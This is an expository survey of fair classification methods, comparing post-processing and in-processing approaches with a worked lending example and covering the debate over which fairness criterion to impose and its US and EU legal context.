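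In lending, equal opportunity usually means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The positive label in this experiment is delinquency, so the criterion instead equalises the share of future delinquents that the model identifies in each age group.

The near-zero gap is also less precise than it looks. Song and colleagues' figures imply that only about 217 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25. The detection rate for that group therefore has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The initial gap of 12.7 points is clearly real, but a remaining gap of several points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Song and colleagues also picked λ = 0.9 from the same results they report, much as SearchFair would have, rather than deriving it from the theory.

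They attribute the rise in the gap at high values of λ to λ leaving the permitted range, but they do not report the limit for these data. By their formula, λ = 0.9 is within the range only if every kind of borrower meets a condition. For any kind with a 50% risk of delinquency, at most 3.6% of those who become delinquent can be under 25. Across all delinquent borrowers the share is 2.2%, so some kinds of borrower probably break the condition, and the best result may also lie outside the range the theorem covers.

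Logistic regression reduced the gap to 0.0051 at λ = 0.4 instead of 0.9. If both loss pairs had been consistent and both models unrestricted, the same λ should have led to the same decisions. Either the two losses were on different scales or the models were too simple to represent the optimal rule. Either way, the developer has to find the right λ by measuring the true gap.

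## 2016 to 2026: exact optimal rules and adjusting thresholds after training

A developer who has to measure the true gap anyway could train the most accurate probability model available, without regard to fairness, and then decide whom to accept at each score in each group. This is called post-processing. In-processing methods, such as the reduction, change the training itself. Menon and Williamson's thresholds show that both approaches lead to the same rule when the probabilities are exact, but with real models they can produce very different rules.

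### Correcting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues gave two versions of the correction in 2016. The first needs only the old classifier's decisions. For each group, the developer chooses the probability of accepting a person the old classifier accepted and the probability of accepting a person it rejected. The expected errors and each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are linear in these probabilities, so for two groups, a linear programme with four variables finds the best correction for equalized odds.

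For the lender's original rule, the solution keeps a random 85% of group a's acceptances. In group b, it keeps every acceptance and adds a random 33% of the people the lender turned down. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0.79 and a false-positive rate of 0.47, with 67 expected errors, compared with 57 for the best rule under this criterion. The correction does worse because it does not use the bands, so all its extra acceptances in group b come from the bottom band.

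The second version starts from a score. As the threshold falls, a group's false-positive and true-positive rates both rise and trace out its ROC curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates. With one fixed threshold per group, that can happen only where the two curves meet, which may be only at the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. The lender's four other points, written as (false-positive rate, true-positive rate), are (0.11, 0.56) and (0.56, 0.94) for group a, and (0.02, 0.23) and (0.21, 0.69) for group b, so no two coincide.

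Choosing at random between two thresholds (relaxation in the sense of mixing) also lets a group reach every point on the line between the pairs of rates those thresholds produce. The lender's two lines cross at a false-positive rate of 0.18 and a true-positive rate of 0.62, which is the rule with 57 errors. In general, the best shared point is on the lower of the two curves, so the group whose repayment is harder to predict limits the result for both. Equal opportunity requires only one of the two rates to match, so it needs no randomisation if the score has no ties.

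Hardt and colleagues also prove that a rule using only an applicant's group and exact repayment probability can match any fair classifier, however many features the classifier uses. For each applicant, the rule draws a random stand-in from the same group with the same repayment probability and applies the classifier to the stand-in. Because the stand-in is exactly as likely to repay, every group's rates and the expected errors stay the same.

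If the score is not exact, the corrected rule's error rate is at most 2√2 × d above the best possible, where d is the largest difference, at any threshold, between a group's true-positive or false-positive rate under the score and under the exact probabilities. At d = 0.01, the bound allows nearly 6 extra errors in 200. For the lender, equalized odds itself adds about 8 in 200.

### A population where the correction fails

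In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a population in which correcting a predictor after training does no better than a coin toss. In one version, half the applicants repay. Predicting that everyone in group 1 repays and everyone in group 0 defaults is right for 95% of applicants. A yes-or-no feature X matches repayment for 90%, and is independent of group once repayment is known.

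The most accurate classifier ignores X, accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. A correction based only on these decisions has to treat everyone in a group alike, so to satisfy equalized odds it must give all applicants the same chance of acceptance. The corrected classifier is wrong half the time, whereas the rule "accept if X is yes" satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

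This failure depends on training having discarded the probabilities. A model trained with the 0-1 or hinge loss learns only whether repayment is more likely than default. The exact probabilities still vary with X within each group. They are 0.99 and 0.68 in group 1, and 0.32 and 0.01 in group 0. A developer who has them can recover the good rule by setting thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0.

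In a second example, the model may use only one feature. Even training with squared loss, which normally yields probabilities, then selects group membership as that feature, and the correction again returns a constant. The constant has a squared loss of 0.25, while the best fair model that uses one feature has a loss of at most 0.09. Restrictions like this are common in practice because any model trained on limited data has to be restricted.

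Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be enforced during training. They proposed training on half the data with some slack in the constraint, then correcting the result on the other half. The first step is computationally intractable in general, so they also proposed a surrogate relaxation that matches only averages of products of the variables instead of requiring full independence. Even checking a finished rule takes a lot of data. For a population like the lender's, their theorem requires about 57,000 applicants to distinguish a perfectly fair rule from one with a gap of 0.10 at 95% confidence.

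### Errors added per unit of gap

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the optimal rule from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that a test with a limited number of false alarms detects the most real effects if it allows false alarms only where each one brings the most detections. In fair classification the limit is on disparity between groups, and the optimal rule allows disparity only where each unit of it adds the most accuracy.

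Accepting an applicant with repayment probability η, instead of rejecting them, lowers the expected errors by 2η − 1. It also changes the gap by some weight w. If p_a is group a's share of all applicants, p_(a,1) the share who are in a and would repay, and p_(a,0) the share who are in a and would default, the weights for a member of group a are

- 1/p_a for demographic parity,
- η/p_(a,1) for equal opportunity,
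- (1 − η)/p_(a,0) for false-positive parity.

Members of group b have the same weights with b's shares and a minus sign. The optimal rule accepts when

2η − 1 > t × w,

where t is the price per unit of gap. For demographic parity, this puts group a's threshold at 1/2 + t/(2p_a). (The corollary in which Zeng and colleagues list the rules leaves out the 2 in that denominator.)

The lender can close its gap in three ways. The table gives the expected number of errors each way adds among 200 applicants, per full unit of gap.

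| Change | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | False-positive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject group a's middle band | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| Reject group a's top band | 80 | 57 | 288 |
| Accept group b's bottom band | 60 | 117 | 46 |

Under every criterion, the first change adds the fewest errors per unit of gap closed, so the lender makes it until the gap is closed. Demographic parity requires applying it to the whole band, which adds 0.40 × 20 = 8 errors. False-positive parity requires applying it to 77% of the band, which adds about 6. This tradeoff is the same for everyone in the band, so the lender has to choose the 77% at random.

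Equalized odds needs two Lagrange multipliers, which for the lender are 0.23 on the false-positive gap and −0.16 on the true-positive gap. The second is negative because closing only the false-positive gap leaves group b with the higher true-positive rate, 0.69 versus 0.65.

Zeng and colleagues state that, when scores have no ties, one fixed threshold per group is optimal for equalized odds at any positive slack, but this can't be true in general. If one group's ROC curve is far above the other's, fixed thresholds give the groups similar true and false positive rates only near the corners of the ROC plot, and randomised thresholds give far fewer errors.

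### Resampling, reweighting and thresholding

The same paper turns the rule into three training methods. For demographic parity, the lender's thresholds are 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b, and each method reaches them differently.

1. Resampling drops a third of group a's repayers and a third of group b's defaulters at random. Group a's middle band then has 16 repayers and 16 defaulters, so an ordinary classifier is indifferent about it.
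2. Reweighting charges 0.4 for rejecting a repayer in group a and 0.6 for accepting a defaulter there, and the reverse in group b. These costs are half the weights that the reduction reaches for the same lender, so they define the same problem.
3. Thresholding trains one ordinary probability model and applies 0.6 and 0.4 to its output.

Resampling, reweighting and thresholding all use binary search to find the right weight on the fairness constraint, as SearchFair does. Only thresholding avoids retraining at each step of the search.

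Zeng and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated data whose best possible accuracy is known. With 10,000 training examples and a permitted selection-rate gap of 0.10, the optimum was 73.6%. Resampling reached 73.5% and the other two methods reached 73.6%, with average gaps of 0.100. When they required a gap of zero, all three reached 72.2% against an optimum of 72.7% and left a gap of 0.013.

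The simulation suited the methods because the optimal boundaries were straight lines and the model was logistic regression. With neural networks on real data, the methods differed more. On Adult, with a requested gap of 0.08, resampling produced a gap of 0.075, reweighting 0.079 and thresholding 0.082. On the smaller COMPAS data, with a requested gap of 0.06, resampling produced 0.056 and reweighting 0.087.

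### Several attributes and several classes

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend the rule to several protected attributes by treating each combination as its own group. For example, four races, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups. As in the reduction, there is a limit on how far each group's rate can be above or below the overall rate, and the rule needs only one multiplier per group.

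For an attribute-blind classifier, the optimal rule adjusts the threshold by a weighted sum of the applicant's probabilities of belonging to each of the 24 groups. Yang and colleagues cover ratios as well as differences, and also equal error rates. Limiting the gaps between combinations of race, sex and age also limits the gaps for each attribute separately.

Many decisions have more than two outcomes, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) express demographic parity as 2 × groups × classes inequalities and equalized odds as 2 × groups × classes² inequalities.

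| Groups | Classes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 24 | 2 | 96 | 192 |
| 24 | 5 | 240 | 1,200 |

With two classes, half of these are duplicates, because a group's acceptance and rejection rates add up to 1. For two groups, that leaves 4 and 8 rows, the same as in the reduction.

Chzhen and colleagues take any trained model, estimate the cost of each possible prediction, add a penalty for each constraint and choose the prediction with the lowest total. When predictions tie, the rule may choose among them at random. The same method can limit how often a model declines to predict, or how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the cost estimates are.

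Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, give both an in-processing and a post-processing version of the optimal rule, under the name OptFair. For demographic parity, an attribute-blind classifier gives class j the score

η_j(x) + Σ λ_(j,a) × (1 − p_a(x)/ω_a),

summed over the groups, and picks the class with the highest score. Here η_j(x) is the probability of class j, p_a(x) the chance that the applicant belongs to group a, and ω_a that group's share of the population. If group a receives class j too often, λ_(j,a) is positive and lowers the score of class j for people who are more likely than average to be in a.

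The class with the highest score can change abruptly, which makes the multipliers hard to fit. OptFair therefore rewards slightly random decisions, with a setting τ controlling the amount of randomness. The paper calls this a "relaxed version" of the problem. It is closest to a surrogate relaxation, since a smooth objective replaces one with jumps, but the constraint still applies to the randomised classifier's actual rates. With exact probabilities, the smoothing raises the error rate by at most τ × log(number of classes), which is 0.016 for five classes at τ = 0.01.

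### Which route does better in experiments

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* is the largest direct comparison. Cruz and Hardt suspected that earlier studies had underrated post-processing. Those studies usually required it to remove the entire gap between groups while allowing other methods to leave some of the gap, and they often gave the other methods a better underlying model.

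Slack was the easier problem to fix. Standard software could equalise error rates exactly but could not leave a chosen gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that can. (They call a permitted gap "relaxation", meaning slack.)

For the second problem, they invented unprocessing, which takes a fairness-trained model and resets its group thresholds to maximize accuracy alone. Suppose a rival's model satisfies equalized odds but makes 57 errors, while the lender's original rule makes 49 errors but has wide gaps between groups. Neither is better on both accuracy and fairness. If new thresholds bring the rival's model to 49 errors as well, its score is no more informative than the lender's, and the lender can match the rival's fairness by adjusting its own thresholds.

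In their experiment, Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary learners: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these learners with five fairness methods, including the reduction's main algorithm and its grid search. They trained each of the 20 with 50 random settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset and 11,000 across 11 scenarios. The main datasets were five US census tasks with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows and four racial groups.

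On each dataset, they chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and varied its group thresholds on validation data. On the test data, the resulting curve matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of equalized-odds violation. Among the fairness methods, the reduction and a fairness-aware version of gradient boosting did best, but the reduction took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

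I find this convincing for large tables of data when the lender is allowed to use group membership. Gradient boosting probably estimates the probabilities well there, and the 2016 theorem then implies that other methods can gain little. The result is weaker evidence about small datasets, and no evidence about images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Fairness methods may still be useful during training. Some of them had higher test accuracy than plain gradient boosting, possibly because they used more computation, and the procedure could start from such a model and vary its thresholds.

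Later authors still disagree about how well in-processing works. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that enforces fairness on validation data, cites a study in which the best in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises them together. That argument holds for a restricted model and an exact optimiser, but it does not give in-processing an advantage when the scores are already close to exact. Validation data matter whether fairness is enforced during or after training, because an overfitted model's error rates on its training data are misleading.

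The newest comparisons are inconclusive. In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, the best post-processing methods had smaller fairness gaps than the reduction. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran Fairlearn's threshold optimiser in eight evaluations across different domains and found that it helped in some cases and harmed in others. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared their two versions only with other methods of the same type. When they trained with a constraint and then post-processed, the results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, with a slight improvement in some cases.

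### Estimating the best possible trade-off

All these studies rank methods against each other, so even the top-ranked method could be far from the optimum. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the optimum in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. Their method needs only each person's group and soft label (the probability that the person's true label is positive), without features or a trained classifier.

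Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(c, 1 − c), where c is the soft label. For the lender, this gives 49 errors in 200. With a constraint, the method splits the soft labels into two halves. It uses the first half to estimate the group shares and, for a given weight on the constraint, the optimal threshold in each group. It then applies these thresholds to the second half to compute the expected errors and the gap. Repeating this for different weights, chosen by halving the range, traces the whole curve.

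Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with the reduction, OxonFair, Buyl and colleagues' penalties and MIFPO. They used simulated data with exact soft labels, images that many people had labelled, and the Adult data. Except for MIFPO under demographic parity, the other methods' curves were above the estimated optimum, meaning more errors at the same gap. MIFPO optimises a separate lower bound that may be impossible for any classifier to reach. Many of the methods were also well above the minimum error even without a fairness limit, so part of their distance from the optimum comes from the underlying model. This fits Cruz and Hardt's complaint about unequal base models.

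The distances on Adult are less reliable because its soft labels came from a logistic regression, and the method computes expected errors from those labels without checking them against real outcomes. Suppose an overconfident model gave the lender's bands probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The estimated minimum would be about 32 errors, although no rule can make fewer than 49, so any classifier scored on real outcomes would look further from the optimum than it is.

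Sampling error adds to this. The theorem requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second half alone to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The Adult dataset has fewer than 50,000 people, though the estimates varied little over five runs.

### One predictor for many constraints

A bank may not know at training time which criterion a regulator will ask for, or how large a gap it will permit. Training one predictor that supports good rules for all these criteria and gaps would help.

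Calibration within each group is not enough. Suppose the lender's score for group b is 0.9 in the top band and 0.33 for everyone else. This score is calibrated, because 30 of those other 90 people repay. But it no longer separates the middle band from the bottom one, and the best rule for demographic parity makes 73 errors instead of 57.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the score to be calibrated on every set in a large collection, not just on each group. If the collection includes the middle band, the score of 0.33 fails because 60% of that band repays. The usual training method searches for a set on which the score is wrong, corrects the score there and repeats.

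In 2021, Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues showed that such a predictor, which they called an omnipredictor, can serve many loss functions without retraining. The following year, papers by Lunjia Hu and colleagues and by Ira Globus-Harris and colleagues extended the idea to fairness constraints. Suppose an attribute-aware lender has a score that is calibrated, within each group, on the people accepted by any competing classifier h. The score alone then correctly predicts the number of errors and the group rates, both for h and for any rule that sets thresholds on the score in each group. The lender chooses the fair threshold rule that would be best if the scores were the exact probabilities. This rule is predicted to do at least as well as h, and because the predictions are correct for both rules, it also does at least as well in practice.

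The guarantee covers only competitors that the collection represents, and the predictor may have to be more complex than any of them. In Woodworth and colleagues' population, a score based on the group alone is 0.95 for everyone in group 1. That score is miscalibrated for people with a yes for X, and correcting it produces a score that uses both the group and X. This solves the problem only if the developer is allowed to deploy a model with both features. Checking a larger collection also takes more data, especially for sets with few people.

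### Attribute-blind prediction

Both routes are harder when the finished classifier may not use group membership, but thresholding loses more of its simplicity. The developer can no longer set a separate threshold for each group and, as in Menon and Williamson's method, needs a second model to estimate group membership, which the reduction does not require. The errors of both models then affect the result. Cruz and Hardt's experiment does not help a developer choose between the routes in this case, because the method that performed best sets a separate threshold for each group.

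## What the common form does not decide: which criterion to impose, and whether to impose one

A developer can switch the reduction from demographic parity to equalized odds by changing only the matrix of coefficients. The common form gives a lender or regulator no reason to prefer one matrix to the other, or to use either.

The common form does help those choosing a criterion see what each choice implies. A lender with no fairness constraint would choose the demographic-parity thresholds, 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b, if a bad loan cost 1.5 times as much as a lost customer in group a but only two-thirds as much in group b. Under equalized odds, the reduction weights a mistake about someone in group b about a ninth as much as the same mistake about someone in group a. A regulator who chose equalized odds to protect group b would probably not have chosen those weights directly.

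### The case for a single threshold

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies decisions to detain or release defendants awaiting trial. It counts the benefit of detaining someone who would commit a violent crime as 1, and the cost of any detention as c. As in the lender's cost-sensitive problem, the best rule is then a single threshold, which detains everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race. The paper proves that demographic parity and false-positive parity generally require a different threshold for each group, so a court imposing either detains some people while releasing equally risky people from another group.

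"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the loss from imposing fairness criteria, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS data come from. It compares each constrained rule with a single threshold, and requires every rule to detain 30% of defendants.

| Criterion | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
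|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| False-positive parity | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under the single threshold, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

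*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that such gaps are poor evidence of discrimination. To tell whether a court holds two groups to the same standard, an observer should compare the riskiest people it releases in each group. Selection and error rates also depend on how many people are far from the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality. The lender's original rule treats everyone in a band alike, so all its gaps come from differences in how the groups are distributed across the bands.

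The gap between two groups' false-positive rates can close because predictions get worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk scores of black defendants less accurate, the two groups' false-positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than random. Long (2020), in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, goes further and argues that equal false-positive rates do not indicate anything about fairness.

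Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that a constraint can harm every group. Suppose detention is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 25% risk of violent crime. To equalise false-positive rates in Broward County, a court would need thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its explanation only works in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, for whom detention does more harm than good. It would also release black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, which would harm black residents too if the victims mostly live in the same communities.

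In the lender's population, the best rule for equalized odds reduces the expected number of loans from 80 to about 47 in group a and from 40 to about 36 in group b. Repayers in both groups are less likely to get a loan than before, and the lender makes more errors.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for a single threshold requires accurate risk estimates, but courts can record only arrests, not all crimes. In the United States, police are more likely to arrest black people than white people who commit the same drug offences, so a model trained on those arrests overstates black defendants' risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less biased. Loan defaults are easier to record, but a lender observes them only for applicants it accepted.

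Biased labels are a better argument for some constraints than for others. Equal opportunity and equalized odds rely on the same labels as the risk model, so bias in the labels distorts the measured gap as well. Demographic parity does not use the labels, but it corrects only the number of people accepted from each group. The same flawed scores still determine which people are accepted.

A single threshold can also hide discrimination when the score leaves out information. In one of Corbett-Davies and colleagues' examples, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The court sorts black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet a threshold of 30% detains only black defendants.

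The argument also assumes that mistakes cost the same for everyone and that the decision maker counts all the costs. A bank's profits may leave out the benefit of a loan to the borrower's neighbourhood, and a diverse student body may benefit a whole university. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that group-specific thresholds can be justified in such cases. They want decision makers to derive those thresholds from stated costs and benefits, and the resulting thresholds may not equalize rates of any kind across groups.

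One reply is that some aims have no agreed weight relative to errors. Legislators may want public institutions to treat racial groups as equals without being able to say how many more errors they would accept to achieve this, and they can still agree on a permitted gap between groups. But enforcing that limit implicitly gives the gap a weight, which is the multiplier. Before adopting the limit, legislators can look at the multiplier and at how many people in each group would gain or lose, and reconsider if the result is not what they intended.

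### When equal selection rates help

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that reducing a measured disparity can backfire if nobody considers its causes or the consequences of the new policy. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one such consequence, the effect of a loan on the borrower's credit score. Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it, so lending to people who are unlikely to repay can hurt them.

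Suppose repayment adds 60 points and default subtracts 40. A loan then changes the expected score by +50 in the top band, +20 in the middle band and −20 in the bottom band. As the lender accepts more of group b, starting from the top, the gain in the group's average score rises to a peak of 11 points at a selection rate of 0.40, falls to zero at 0.95, and becomes a loss of 1 point if everyone gets a loan. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the selection rate and the change in average score the outcome curve.

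Whether demographic parity helps group b depends on the lender's costs, which the criterion does not mention.

| Cost of a bad loan (a lost customer costs 1) | Selection rates without a constraint, a and b | Rate in both groups under parity | Gain in b's average score without parity | With parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 11 | 3 |

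In the first row, a cautious lender refuses the middle band even though loans would help those applicants. To reach parity, it accepts that band in group b. In the second row, the cheapest way to reach parity is to turn down group a's middle band, so group a loses 40 loans and group b gains nothing. In the third row, the lender reaches parity by accepting 40 people from group b's bottom band, most of whom will default.

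Group sizes matter too. If group b were less than a quarter of applicants, the lender in the second row would also raise b's selection rate to 0.80, because turning down so many people in the larger group would cost it more. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which parity can lower a small group's average score outright. In their model, an unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan it finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score.

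Equal opportunity can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. It gives that group fewer loans than it would get without a constraint if the group has a lower selection rate but a higher true-positive rate. Neither criterion is better for the disadvantaged group in every population.

Liu and colleagues also study a "relaxation" that penalizes the gap with weight λ instead of requiring it to be zero. This is closest to slack, because the lender may keep part of the gap, and the findings are qualitatively the same.

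Their model supports one of the replies to the single-threshold argument. If a lender systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, so a fairness constraint helps in more situations.

They also propose maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. With a large enough limit, the cautious lender would accept group b's middle band and stop before the bottom one. This approach needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower, which is harder to obtain than a selection rate. The basic model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the average score unchanged.

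### The multiplier as a weight on a group

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) compare a classifier to a social planner who distributes a limited good. The planner gives each person a weight and maximises the weighted sum of everyone's benefits. For any set of decisions, Hu and Chen find weights under which the planner would have made the same choices. A person who gains less from the good needs a larger weight to justify receiving it. The constraint's multiplier, or shadow price, measures how much the learner's loss would fall if the permitted gap were slightly larger.

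The lender's multipliers have a similar interpretation. To reach demographic parity, the reduction penalizes the lender by 0.2 errors for each loan to group a and rewards it by the same amount for each loan to group b. Only the penalty changes any decisions. The reward is too small to make the lender accept group b's bottom band, where each loan adds 0.6 expected errors. If a planner kept the reward but dropped the penalty, the lender would return to its original rule and group b would lose nothing.

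Hu and Chen's main result describes what happens as a developer tightens the fairness limit on a support vector machine trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, a surrogate relaxation. A small tightening may shift the decision boundary without changing anyone's label, so the learner's loss rises and nobody benefits. At certain points a person crosses the boundary and may gain or lose a positive label. On the Adult data, the share of each group with a positive label rose and fell irregularly as the limit changed. Some tighter limits gave Pareto-dominated results, meaning a looser limit was better for at least one party and worse for none.

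A tighter covariance limit does not guarantee a smaller true gap, but both groups can lose loans even without this surrogate, as they do under the lender's equalized-odds rule, which uses exact rates. By contrast, an attribute-aware lender that initially favours group a can reach exact demographic parity at minimum cost without taking any loans from group b, because every increase in λ lowers b's threshold or leaves its decisions unchanged.

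Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by its share of positive labels. Liu and colleagues' model shows why that measure can be wrong for loans. Hu and Chen also acknowledge reasons to limit inequality that a sum of individual benefits does not capture.

### Parity through proxies

Group-specific thresholds openly use the protected attribute. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use it only during training, as the attribute-blind version of the reduction does. These methods have to reach parity through features that reveal group membership.

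They demonstrate this with simulated hiring data in which only work experience matters, men have more of it on average, and women tend to have longer hair. When they applied Zafar and colleagues' constraint, the classifier nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

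The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose it can't use group membership but knows which of two districts each applicant lives in. In every band, 90% of group a live in the south and 90% of group b live in the north. Within a band, district doesn't help predict repayment. The rule that reaches demographic parity with the fewest expected errors, about 61, turns down the middle band in the south and accepts about 13% of the bottom band in the north. The lender would expect 57 errors if it could use the group and 97 if it saw only the band. Under the district rule, three middle-band applicants from group b lose their loans because they live in the south, and four from group a keep theirs because they live in the north.

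Lipton and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, group thresholds are at least as accurate as any attribute-blind rule with the same selection rates. They also tested both approaches on about 9,000 applications to a graduate programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The blind method switched 43 students to rejection, 5 of them women. At the same accuracy, the blind method reached a selection ratio of 77.6% and group thresholds reached 78.3%. Group thresholds could also raise the ratio to nearly 100% while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy, which the blind method could not do.

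### What the law permits

US employment law forbids both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and unjustified disparate impact. An employer that sets separate thresholds to reduce disparate impact risks committing disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An attribute-blind rule avoids that prohibition on its face, but as Lipton and colleagues point out, intentional discrimination through proxies also counts as disparate treatment. They use the terms "treatment parity" and "impact parity" for the technical criteria because a classifier can satisfy both and still be unlawful.

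Federal agencies largely turned away from disparate impact in 2026, and the planned withdrawal of the four-fifths guidelines is part of that shift. The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that these cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

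The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which it now considers inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. ABC News reported in July 2026 that the administration wants to end the annual reports on workforce composition by race and sex that large employers have filed for 60 years. These reports do not contain selection rates, but ending the reports would leave regulators with less information about where to look for gaps.

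Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. Some states also have broader laws. A US employer in late 2026 therefore faces less federal pressure to close a selection gap, but still risks liability if it closes one by using different thresholds for different groups.

European Union data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be insufficient, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed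 extending this permission beyond high-risk systems.

This permission lets a developer measure a gap and train a model to reduce it, but it does not authorise different thresholds for different groups. Those thresholds fall under EU equality law, which allows some positive action. In employment cases, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men, but accepted a preference that allows each candidate to be considered individually. A fixed threshold for each group does not allow individual consideration.
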